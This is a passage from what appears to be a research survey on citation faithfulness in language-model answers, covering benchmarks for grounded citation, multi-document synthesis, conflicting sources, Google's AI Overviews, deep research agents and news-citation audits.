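The benchmark averages the two judges' scores. If the judges made errors at these rates on every model, a perfectly grounded model would score about 78%, barely above Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates probably vary between models, so 78% is a rough estimate, but much of the roughly 25-point gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and a perfect score could be judging error.

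Google's models also lead a benchmark that Google runs and a Gemini model helps to judge, so the results may be biased. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025), which presents a separate leaderboard, somewhat eases this concern. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest rate of unsupported content among 12 selected models, at 6.26%, compared with 11.94% for GPT-4.1 and 16.05% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### What the ferry answer should have said about cost

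A compliant answer would replace sentence 3 and the invented £400,000 in sentence 4 with one sentence that cites document C:

> The timetable review recommends two more evening sailings but does not give their cost.

This abstains only on the missing number and answers the rest. Refusing to answer at all would also have left out the passenger numbers, the satisfaction figure and the recommendation.

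A statement that the cost is missing has to be worded narrowly. "The cost is unknown" goes beyond the sources, because the ferry company may have an estimate that it left out of the review. "None of the documents gives a cost" is true, but a reader would have to go through all three to check it.

A mixed rule would not let the answer keep the £400,000 figure, since the figure was not in the model's training data. At most, the model could add a labelled remark that crew and fuel are usually major costs of extra sailings.

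Automatic scoring may still penalise the compliant sentence. No passage in document C states that the review omits the cost, so a verifier that looks for a supporting passage could mark half of the sentence unsupported. To judge it fairly, the verifier has to check that the figure is missing from the whole document.

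## Citing accurately when several documents are combined

A claim that combines two documents is harder to check than one taken from a single source, because the reader needs both documents to confirm it.

### What combining adds to the task

The ferry's annual report (document A) and passenger survey (document B) show what a model has to do beyond finding the right sentence:

- *Choose between overlapping sources.* If the survey's introduction repeated the 2025 total of 1.2 million passengers, the model could cite A, B or both. Every option would pass a support check, though A is the better choice because the survey probably copied the figure from it.
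- *Join facts that no single source states.* "Passenger numbers rose in a year when 78% of those surveyed were satisfied" needs A for the rise and B for the percentage.
- *Keep similar documents apart.* Sentence 2 of the ferry answer gets this wrong by crediting the survey's figure to the report.
- *Represent disagreement.* If the survey gave the 2025 total as 1.1 million, the answer would have to report both totals or explain why it chose one.

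Mixing up similar documents is common enough that *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), which sorts mistakes in answers about scientific papers, has a category called "reference confusion". The experts in that study rarely noticed wrong citation details, and one did so only because the error involved the expert's own name. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) describes a case in which a user gave GPT-5.2 a link to a paper by Mian and Sufi. The model credited the paper to Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer, who wrote a related paper that the model had probably used earlier in the conversation.

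### Right answers with missing citations

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, built a test called CiteControl to separate bad citations from bad answers. Each question comes with about 20 short documents, a known answer and a known list of the documents that support it. A program can therefore check the citations without a verifier. The main score measures citation only, and it covers only the questions that the model answered correctly:

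filtered recall = average of (supporting documents among the first *k* citations ÷ all supporting documents)

The limit *k* stops a model from scoring well by citing everything.

Some of the questions need one document, some need a chain of facts from several, and others need a calculation, such as the time between two events. Only some have answers that appear word for word in the supporting document.

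A chain question about the ferry might be "What did passengers complain about most in the year the ferry carried 1.2 million people?" Document A shows that the year was 2025, and document B gives the complaint. A model that answers "late boats" and cites only B has a recall of 1/2, because B doesn't show which year had 1.2 million passengers.

Buchmann and Gurevych tested 18 models from the Mistral, Llama, Phi, Qwen and GPT families. The table gives filtered recall, in percent, for five of these models.

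| Model | RepliQA: one document, answer stated | BoolQ-M: one document, answer implied | MuSiQue: chain of two to four documents | NeoQA: chain or time span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 100 | 87.0 | 93.8 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 99.6 | 99.9 | 80.5 | 91.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 76.1 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.2 | 98.8 | 49.1 | 61.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 41.4 | 44.6 | 14.1 | 8.6 |

Input length can't explain the drop from RepliQA to MuSiQue, since the model reads about 1,650 words in both. NeoQA's inputs are more than three times as long, yet most models cited better there than on MuSiQue. The size of the cited unit probably isn't the cause either, because the MuSiQue documents are single paragraphs, and Wang and colleagues found citation quality highest at that size.

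On chain questions, models tended to cite the document that contained the answer and leave out the ones that led to it. They usually cited too few documents, and for most models outside the GPT family, later citations were also less accurate than the first. Most models did better on time-span questions, where neither document states the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that when one document contains the answer word for word, models favor it over the others when citing.

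The paper's conclusion that all models fail in complex cases is fair for the smaller open models but too strong for GPT-5.2, which cited about seven eighths of the supporting documents on MuSiQue and a larger share on NeoQA.

Filtering out wrong answers changes recall substantially. GPT-5.2's recall on all MuSiQue questions was 80.2%, and it answered 68.6% of them correctly, which implies a recall of about 65% when its answer was wrong. But the filter also means that each model is scored on a different set of questions, probably an easier set if it answers few correctly. Qwen3-0.6B answered only about 27 of the 2,417 MuSiQue questions correctly and scored 50.0%, above the 40.9% of the larger Qwen3-1.7B.

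### Several documents or just more text

Adding documents usually makes the input longer, so a fall in accuracy could come from the number of documents or from the length. Levy, Mazor and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *More Documents, Same Length*. They took MuSiQue questions with 20 documents, removed irrelevant ones in stages, and filled the space with more text from the remaining articles. This kept the input length and the position of the relevant passages about the same. With fewer documents, answers improved by 5% to 10% for Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 and hardly changed for Qwen2. The study did not measure citations.

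The larger models did better with more documents when the extra ones were random Wikipedia paragraphs instead of related ones, so the harm seems to come more from the documents' similarity than from their number.

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, tested similarity directly, again by scoring answers and not citations. They gave two small models one passage with the answer and 19 similar passages without it, then replaced 15 of the 19 with less related passages of the same length. Phi-2's F1 score was 0.704 with the right passage alone, 0.459 with the similar passages and 0.516 after the replacement. The share of the loss recovered was

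(0.516 − 0.459) ÷ (0.704 − 0.459) ≈ 0.23

The figure for Qwen2.5-1.5B is also 0.23. The remaining loss could come from length, the number of passages or the four similar passages that remain. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the gain in F1 shrank from 0.068 to 0.020 when the passages were 80 words long instead of 50, so the effect depends heavily on the set-up. The answer was always in one passage, so this tests keeping documents apart rather than combining them.

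The PDF benchmark by Ma and colleagues tests newer models on both content and citation. Some questions are about one document, some are about several documents of which one is relevant, and some are about several of which two or more are relevant. If irrelevant text were the only problem, models would score similarly on the last two groups.

| | One document | Several, one relevant | Several, two or more relevant |
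|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview: answer score | 86.7 | 88.0 | 82.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview: essential evidence located | 68.9 | 69.4 | 55.3 |
| GPT-5.4: answer score | 87.6 | 88.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-5.4: essential evidence located | 35.9 | 25.7 | 25.7 |

Gemini's score fell 14 points when it needed evidence from more than one document, but did not fall when the extra documents were irrelevant. GPT-5.4 found less evidence with several documents, whether or not the extra ones were relevant. On the strict score, which requires both a good answer and good evidence, 18 of the 20 models did worse with several relevant documents than with one. Each group contains different questions, so some of these differences may be due to question difficulty.

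I think these results and CiteControl are good evidence that combining documents is hard even when the input is short. CiteControl is the strongest evidence because its one-document and chain questions have inputs of nearly the same size. Long inputs add a separate difficulty, and a later section reports how accuracy falls as research agents search more.

### Where a document sits in the input

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, found that a document's position also affects how accurately models summarise it. They had models from 2024 and earlier summarise sets of documents or sections, then used a small verifier to compare every summary sentence with each document. This measures only content, not citations. Summaries tended to be more accurate about documents at the beginning and end than about those in the middle, although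 on some sets this was true only of the beginning. Telling a model to pay attention to a particular part of the input helped moderately. Summarising the documents separately and merging the results made the summaries less faithful.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The verifier had a balanced accuracy of only 63.3% against human labels, where guessing would get 50%. The scoring also compares each sentence with one document at a time and keeps the best match. A correct sentence that combined the ferry's passenger total with its satisfaction figure would fail, since neither document supports all of it. The method may count some accurate synthesis as errors.

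### Summaries of several documents

In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) studied how the number of documents affects hallucination in summaries. They used artificial news articles and conversations whose facts researchers had listed in advance. Five models summarised what 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10 documents said about a given subtopic, using bullet points without citations. GPT-4o-mini then compared each bullet point with the list, and any that matched none of the listed facts counted as hallucinated.

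By this definition, up to 45% of the content in news summaries and up to 75% in conversation summaries was hallucinated. Going from 2 to 10 documents changed the share by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash, but the summaries left out more of the listed facts as the number of documents grew.

The researchers examined over 700 bullet points from two-document summaries and found that most errors in the news summaries were vague, repetitive or off-subtopic statements, so the 75% shouldn't be read as a rate of fabrication. Fabrications made up 0% to 9% of the errors and distorted details 9% to 37%, depending on the model and task. A true statement about the wrong subtopic breaks the user's instruction but not the sources-only rule.

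A variation of the task tells us more about synthesis because the models had to report only information that at least two documents shared. The hallucination rate rose by about 10 percentage points for news and 4 for conversations. In this version, well over half of the errors in news summaries were information that the documents did not share.

Belem and colleagues also asked the models about related subtopics that none of the documents discussed and told them to reply "No insights found". GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote a summary anyway in up to 79% of cases and GPT-4o in up to 44%. The models gave that reply less often as the number of documents grew.

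All five models are now old. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) is the closest newer test, though it uses questions instead of summaries and also has no citations. Roig generated documents from a database, so the correct answers were known, and asked 35 open models about people, things or details that the documents did not contain. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented an answer in 1.19% of cases, and other leading models did so in 5% to 7%. At 200,000 tokens, every model tested invented an answer in more than 10% of cases.

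These rates are much lower than GPT-4o's 44%, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Some of the rise may reflect which models remained, because only 11 could take 200,000 tokens, and GLM 4.5, one of the best at the shorter length, was not among them. That can't explain all of the rise, because individual models also got worse. GLM 4.5's overall accuracy fell from about 97% at 32,000 tokens to 87% at 128,000. The test doesn't show whether the extra length or the extra documents caused the decline.

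### Sources that disagree

Citation recall and precision don't register disagreement between sources. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure it by comparing each claim with every document separately. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it, and its severity is

contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

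If the ferry survey gave the 2025 total as 1.1 million, a claim that simply stated 1.2 million would score 1/2. The claim "The report gives 1.2 million and the survey 1.1 million" would score 0, because each document supports part of it and neither contradicts it. The measure depends on the answer's content, not on which documents it cites.

On 100 questions with conflicting web pages, about half of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's answers were conflicted. Prompts that asked for balance lowered the share only from 51.3% to 50.2%, and the stronger of the two prompts raised it for Qwen3-32B. But average severity was 0.146 across all of GPT-5.4 Mini's claims, so in the conflicted ones contradicting documents made up at most

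0.146 ÷ 0.513 ≈ 28%

on average. Many of these claims probably followed the majority of the sources and left out a minority view, which is less serious than choosing arbitrarily between equal sides.

Models also fail to mention conflicts in short inputs. *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) placed contradictory statements in texts of about 1,000 words, and models nearly always gave one answer without mentioning the other. The prompt asked for only a name, which discourages explanation, but models still left most conflicts unreported without that instruction.

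Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, studied what makes a model choose one side. The dataset, GroupQA, has 1,635 contested yes-or-no questions and 15,058 documents, about nine per question. The study measured changes in the models' answers and didn't involve citations. In one experiment, four models received either different documents that opposed their initial answer or paraphrases of a single opposing document. Paraphrases changed the answer more often in every model, by 6 to 12 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-70B, the rates were 69.8% with paraphrases and 62.9% with different documents.

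This would matter for the ferry answer if two news articles had copied the survey's figure of 1.1 million. A model might then treat the three documents as stronger evidence than the annual report, although the figure in all three comes from the survey.

The experiment shows that repetition can persuade a model, but I am less sure that it persuades more than independent evidence. With only one or two documents, different documents persuaded Llama-3.1-70B more than paraphrases did. Questions had fewer than five documents per side on average, while one document can be paraphrased any number of times, so the sets of paraphrases may have been larger than the sets of different documents. Many documents were also poor evidence. One that supposedly argued against the economic benefits of diamond mining was a bibliography entry.

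Repetition had less effect when the models began with one document on each side, although paraphrases sometimes remained more persuasive for the smaller models. Order had a small effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its initial answer when the document that agreed with it came first. DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2024), in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, had similarly found that summaries by models up to GPT-4 were too sensitive to the order of the inputs and not sensitive enough to the balance of positive and negative ones.

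Naphade recommends removing duplicates and randomising the order of documents. The models detected conflicts at rates above 89%, so asking them which side each document takes may also help.

### Which supporting source gets the credit

When several sources support the same claim, a citation can be correct and still depend on something irrelevant, such as layout. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, tested this with GPT-5.4, which searched the web to answer everyday questions. From the saved searches, they selected 113 pairs of pages that supported the same fact. They made two versions of one page in each pair, one in continuous prose and one with headings and lists, and had the model write the answer again with everything else unchanged. They also swapped the order of the two pages.

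The study measures which page gets cited and assumes that the cited page supports the claim. The target page received 0.50 more citations per answer when it was rewritten as structured text (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.84), with no clear change in the competing page's citations or in the total. In one pair about passport rules, the target page received no citations as prose and three or four as structured text.

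It is less clear whether structure helps a page get cited at all. The estimated increase was 4.5 percentage points, with an interval from −1.4 to 10.4, and the two versions also differed somewhat in wording. When Selvam and Ghosh kept the words identical and only put each sentence on its own line, the page was cited more often across all pairs but less often in a subset they reran. Publishers therefore can't conclude that adding lists will get them cited more often.

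A page's rank in the search results affects its chance of being cited much less than it appears to. The model cited 85.1% of pages that first appeared at rank one and 42.8% of those at rank five, a gap of 42.3 percentage points. Moving a page above its competitor raised its chance of being cited by 7.9 points, which was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In 56 other pairs, the increase was 0.0 points. Most of the 42.3-point gap probably arises because search engines put more relevant pages first.

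Chance also has a large influence on whether an answer cites a given page. When the researchers generated 120 answers again from identical inputs, the decision to cite the target page changed in 15% of them. A developer who compares two systems on one answer per question could easily mistake this variation for a difference in how well they cite.

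## Citations in deployed search and research tools

Seo and colleagues report that when Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited AI search engines in 2023, citations fully supported only 51.5% of statements. AI search has changed a great deal since then, so the figure is a baseline for comparison, not an estimate for current tools.

Outsiders who test a public search tool usually don't know exactly which documents the model had, whereas researchers running a controlled test do. The outsiders have to collect the cited pages themselves, sometimes after a page has moved or become unavailable, and decide how much of each page counts as the source.

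### Google's AI Overviews

AI Overviews are the summaries Google shows with its search results. At the request of the New York Times, the AI company Oumi tested them on SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of just over 4,000 difficult factual questions. Webb (2026) describes the method in *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*. Software entered each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages its citations linked to. GPT-5 compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own verifier, HallOumi++, checked every claim against the linked passages.

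Oumi was able to assess 1,609 overviews written by Gemini 3 in early 2026:

| Result | Overviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, with every claim supported | 630 | 39% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 842 | 52% |
| Incorrect | 137 | 9% |

The sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims. A far smaller share of the overviews passed in full, because each overview had about three claims on average and failed if any one of them was unsupported.

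GPT-5 checked only the answer to the question, while HallOumi++ checked everything in the overview, so the 52% doesn't mean that half of Google's answers had no supporting evidence. An overview could give a musician's birthplace correctly, cite a good source for it, and still fail because of an unsupported remark about the musician's school.

Oumi also compared claims only with the cited passages, not with the whole pages. Most citations in AI Overviews link to a particular passage on a page, and Oumi kept only the overviews whose citations were all of this kind. Webb acknowledges that Gemini may use other text on the cited pages, or pages that Google doesn't show. A claim with its evidence two paragraphs below the linked passage would count as unsupported, even though a reader could find it on the page. The share of claims that the full pages support is probably higher than 67%.

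Some errors in Google's AI Overviews came from misreporting a good source. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google found the right website, which lists Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but the overview claimed there was no record of his induction.

Oumi had run the same test in late 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews. It could compare the two models on 158 questions:

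| | Gemini 2 | Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect | 11% | 6% |
| Correct, with every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct, with at least one unsupported claim | 37% | 56% |
| Unsupported claims, as a share of correct answers only | 37 ÷ 89 = 42% | 56 ÷ 94 = 60% |

The 37% and 56% figures are shares of all 158 answers, and the last row gives the shares for correct answers alone. Some press reports, including The Decoder's, wrongly gave 37% and 56% as shares of the correct answers.

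A rise of 19 percentage points is hard to explain by chance, even with only 158 questions. But the comparison counts overviews rather than claims, so if Gemini 3 wrote longer overviews, the extra length would account for some of the rise. The 158 questions are also less than 4% of the dataset and include only those for which Oumi obtained usable citations in both rounds.

Google spokesperson Ned Adriance said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about 3%, and leaves readers to decide whether Google's product needs to be tested on Google's dataset.

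That reply deals reasonably well with the wrong answers, which could not have affected the 67% anyway because the support check doesn't use the known answers. The reply doesn't address Google's other point. SimpleQA includes only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during selection, and many ordinary searches are probably easier.

Oumi also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells a platform for building models like its verifier, which Webb's article advertises. HallOumi++ was not public when the article appeared, so other researchers could not repeat the check with it. People reviewed its judgements on small samples. In one sample of 25 accurate overviews, it made no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Errors that rare could not explain why a third of claims failed, but 25 overviews contain only about 75 claims, and verifiers disagree enough that an independent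 one might find a noticeably different failure rate.

### Cited reports from research agents

A deep research agent searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* tested 14 models on 130 research questions. The researchers, from the consulting firm PwC, ran the models in an agent they configured themselves, so the results don't directly measure the research modes of ChatGPT or Gemini.

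They checked whether each citation's link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence, and whether the page supported the sentence's facts. The table gives the results for seven of the models, in percent.

| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7 | 95.7 | 76.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9 | 91.1 | 68.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3 | 92.3 | 58.8 |
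| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2 | 83.9 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1 | 80.7 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0 | 93.7 | 47.7 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3 | 87.4 | 38.9 |

All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google gave working links at least 94% of the time, but the facts checked out in only 39% to 77% of cases. The three open models produced a valid cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

Opening a citation's link and glancing at the page is a poor way to check whether the page supports the claim. Every GPT-5.4 link in the table worked and nearly all led to a relevant page, but fewer than half of the citations passed the fact check.

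Newer models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 points below Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2. All 14 models are older than the leading ones of late 2026, but given these drops between versions, their successors may not be better.

### Whether more searching makes citations worse

The same researchers varied how many times two of the models could use their tools, mainly to search and open pages. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed the fact check.

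| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Links worked and pages were on topic more than 92% of the time at every depth. *Cited but Not Verified* attributes the fall to information overload, in which a model that has read more pages is more likely to mix up their contents. This is plausible, but several features of the test could also lower the scores.

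The parser also applies each citation to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage, so the score drops if the cited page supports only the last sentence. An agent that has read more may write more sentences between citations, which would lower its score even if its sentences were no less accurate.

The judge also compares each sentence with one source at a time, so it can fail a correct sentence that combines facts from two. A model that searches more has more facts to combine, so the judge could wrongly fail more of its sentences.

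A citation scores 0 if the page contradicts the claim, doesn't contain it, or leaves the judge uncertain. The paper calls the result "factual accuracy", but a citation for a true claim still scores 0 if the claim isn't on the cited page. To calibrate the judge, people reviewed only 50 to 100 of its decisions, and the paper doesn't report how often they agreed with it.

Strict scoring of uncertain cases and weak calibration probably lower scores at every depth, so they don't explain the decline well. The rules for extending citations and for judging sources separately may explain it better, because their effect could grow as reports get longer and combine more pages.

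The samples may also have been small. The paper doesn't give the number of citations at each depth, but Claude's three scores at ten tool calls (92.3%, 92.3% and 74.4%) could have come from as few as 39 judgements.

GPT-5.4's 16.7% looks particularly unreliable. The model scored 47.7% in the main test, where the models from the three large companies made between 73 and 211 tool calls. That is well above its score at any limit from 70 to 150 calls in the second test. Claude's smaller but steadier decline is better evidence that long searches reduce accuracy.

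In ordinary search answers, by contrast, Seo and colleagues found that the share of citations that distorted their source fell from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in those with 20 or more. Having many citations therefore doesn't by itself make them less accurate. The difficulty may come from writing a long report from many pages.

The number of supported citations can rise even when the percentage falls. If an agent went from 20 citations with 80% supported to 60 with 58% supported, the number of supported citations would rise from 16 to about 35. The number of unsupported ones would rise much faster, from 4 to about 25, so whether the longer report is better depends on how much checking the reader is willing to do.

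### How errors travel inside a research agent

Many research agents consist of several agents that pass text to one another. A searcher finds pages and summarises them, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit.

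One error in AI-Q concerned a new office of the US Space Force for operations between the Earth and the Moon:

1. The searcher's summary claimed that the office would add its tracking data to joint databases and share it with civilian users. None of the pages it was summarising contained this commitment.
2. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and attached the links that the searcher had supplied.
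3. The orchestrator wrote that there were plans to put the data into shared databases, and kept the links.

The second and third agents represented their input accurately, but the reader still got an invented claim with links to real articles about the right office. The £400,000 in the ferry answer could have arisen the same way, if a searcher added the figure when it summarised the timetable review.

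Rewriting can also make a fabrication harder to notice. In another case, AI-Q's researcher made up a procedure for scheduling computing capacity on a Google service, including commands that aren't in the cited manual. The orchestrator shortened this to a vague statement that the service could schedule capacity limits, and cited the manual. A reader could have tested the commands, but the shortened version gives them much less to check.

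To find where errors began, Hirsch and colleagues compared each agent's sentences with the text that this agent had received. They counted four kinds of mistake:

- the input did not support the sentence
- the sentence relied on input that had no citation
- the agent dropped the citation
- the agent kept only some of the citations it needed

The table gives the percentage of sampled sentences or extracts with a mistake at each of the main stages.

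| Stage | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher: text copied from a page | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Searcher: written summary | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
| Researcher: notes | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter: first draft | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator: final report | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Each AI-Q summary covers several search results, while the other two systems summarize one page at a time. This probably explains much of the gap between 62.0% and the other two rates, and it is consistent with the controlled tests in which combining documents was harder than using one.

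The stages are also difficult to compare because they can run on different models. AI-Q uses GPT-5.2 as its orchestrator and a much smaller model, Nemotron Nano, as its researcher. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model throughout, and its orchestrator made the most mistakes of all. Hirsch and colleagues suspect that the model's strength matters more than its place in the chain, but they did not test this by swapping models.

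The Space Force error is a clear but unusual example. Of the errors that reached AI-Q's final reports, 84.7% began with the orchestrator, 14.8% with the researcher and 0.4% with the searcher. The published counts imply that the searcher caused only one error out of about 236. In MS-Agent, the orchestrator caused 52.6% and the reporter 47.4%, and in TrajectoryKit the orchestrator caused all of them.

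These shares understate the faults from early stages, because the tracing works backwards from the final report and stops at the first fault it finds. If a researcher agent invented a figure and the orchestrator then dropped its citation, the tracing would attribute the error only to the orchestrator.

Most of the errors in AI-Q's final reports were missing or incomplete citations, and about 31% were claims that the agent's input did not support. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors were unsupported claims, and its orchestrator repeatedly attached invented statistics to real sources. The final reports' citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

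MS-Agent sometimes cited the codes of its internal notes, which mean nothing to a reader but which a simple identifier check would catch.

The study covers 20 questions, and GPT-5 mini made the judgements. On 50 sentences from AI-Q, its labels matched human labels 76% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish 3.8% from 62.0%, but not to reliably measure small differences between stages.

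### Answers about the news

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether eight AI search tools credit the right news article. It gave each tool excerpts from 200 articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity had the lowest error rate, at 37%, and Grok 3 the highest, at 94%.

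The researchers had chosen excerpts for which an ordinary Google search listed the original article among its first three results. Some publishers blocked the AI tools from reading their sites, but a tool can still report that it couldn't find an article. ChatGPT identified 134 articles incorrectly, and only 15 of its 200 responses indicated doubt.

Many links were also unusable. For Grok 3, 154 of 200 citations led to error pages. *Cited but Not Verified* found working-link rates of at least 94%, which suggests that links have become more reliable, although the tasks differ. Seo and colleagues still found that between 2.1% and 15.5% of citations pointed to sources that were no longer accessible, with both of Google's models above 14%. One answer cited an official US climate assessment at a government address that had closed months earlier.

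Identifying an excerpt is an unusual request. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, tested requests closer to ordinary use. In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions and rated 2,709 answers.

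They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant sourcing problem in 31%. Sourcing problems included claims that the cited page didn't support, missing sources, and statements about sources that nobody could verify. The 31% therefore includes more than citations that fail to support their claims.

Gemini accounts for more than half of the significant sourcing problems across the four assistants. It had them in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average would be about 18%.

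The wording of the journalists' questions may have made Gemini look worse. Each question began with an instruction such as "Use NPR sources where possible". In 54% of its answers, Gemini named a broadcaster or other source in the text without a link to support the attribution. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked about the Los Angeles fires, Gemini credited several statements to CBC News but listed five sources from other organisations. The EBU and BBC suggest that the instruction may have prompted this. People who don't ask for a particular broadcaster might see less of it, but 42% of Gemini's answers also had no direct link to any source, which the wording is less likely to explain.

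Perplexity made a different mistake when Georgia's public broadcaster asked it whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. It found nothing about this on the broadcaster's website, so it concluded that, according to the broadcaster, Musk had not given one.

The broadcasters have a stake in the results because they want more control over how AI companies use their work. Even so, the share of answers with a significant problem in the BBC's own tests fell from 51% in the first round to 37% in the second. The four assistants have changed since mid-2025, but these figures were still in use when the EBU called for stricter rules in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports.

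### Supported claims from unsuitable sources

Seo and colleagues measured the suitability of sources separately from distortion. For their dataset, CiteTrace, they asked the ten AI search models 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where people ask for specialist advice. They scored each cited page from 1 to 5 according to its type and the subject of the question, and counted scores of 1 or 2 as unsuitable.

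The type of source was the only failure in 19.8% of citations. The pages were real, their purpose fitted the question, and the answers represented them acceptably. These citations make up nearly three quarters of all citations to unsuitable sources.

The score depends on the type of publication, not the quality of the individual page, so a specialist's careful blog post would fail on a medical question and a poor page from an official institution could pass. The 19.8% therefore measures risk, and some of those pages probably gave good information. Panels of specialists did agree closely on which types suit which subjects, so the categories are reasonable.

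The researchers could retrieve only 58.3% of the cited pages. Forums were especially likely to block the researchers' software, and they often count as unsuitable, so the true share of unsuitable sources may be higher.

Most models chose unsuitable sources nearly twice as often for high-stakes questions, such as those about medicine and finance, as for other questions. Seo and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sources did not fully support up to 90% of models' medical answers.

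In one of their examples, a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion but differed in how they cited sources. Anthropic's models cited the US National Institutes of Health and represented it accurately, while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs and distorted them in 80% to 100% of cases.

The choice of sources seems to depend more on the company than on the model. Differences between the five companies explained 96% of the variation in source suitability, and models from the same company usually had similar scores. With the same search system, Perplexity's two models differed by less than two percentage points in their share of unsuitable sources, although the one with step-by-step reasoning distorted 18.0% of its citations and the other distorted 34.1%. Seo and colleagues conclude that the search system largely determines which sources appear.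 That fits the evidence, but with only two models per company, they can't rule out other things that a company's models share, such as their training.

Even a low error rate affects many answers when each has several citations. Claude Sonnet distorted only 13.1% of its citations, but it averaged 12.7 per answer, and 62.9% of its answers contained at least one distorted citation. The share of answers with at least one distorted citation, unsuitable source or mismatched source ranged from 71.3% for Claude Haiku to 96.1% for a reasoning version of Grok.

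## Whether the cited source shaped the answer

To learn where a model got its claims, researchers have to change the documents or the model's internal calculations and see what happens to the answer. Comparing the answer with the pages it cites can't show this.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if it meets three conditions:

- the cited document was among those the model received
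- the document supports the statement
- the document causally affected the statement

Identifier lookups can test the first condition and verifiers can test the second, but the third is much harder. In the full Berlin example, document 1 names the capital of Germany and document 2 praises Berlin's nightlife.

| How the model arrived at "Berlin" and its citation | Cites | Supported | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
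| It took the answer from document 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| It remembered the answer, then found a document that agreed | 1 | Yes | No |
| It remembered the answer, then found a document with the word "Berlin" | 2 | No | No |

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the paper, also gives an example of a document that influences an answer without supporting it. A text that mentions only that Bonn is no longer the capital might lead the model to write "Berlin", but a reader could not confirm that answer from the text.

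Systems that write an answer first and search for supporting documents afterwards fail the third condition, because the documents they cite could not have shaped the answer. Citing while writing makes a faithful citation possible but does not guarantee it.

### Planting words in another document

If a citation is faithful, adding irrelevant text to the other documents should not change it, as long as the answer stays the same. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to write cited answers. The model answered real users' questions using five Wikipedia passages. The researchers then added a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", to the end of a different document and had the model answer again.

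| Document that received the phrase | How often the model cited it for that phrase |
|---|---|
| A random document | 12% (116 of 936) |
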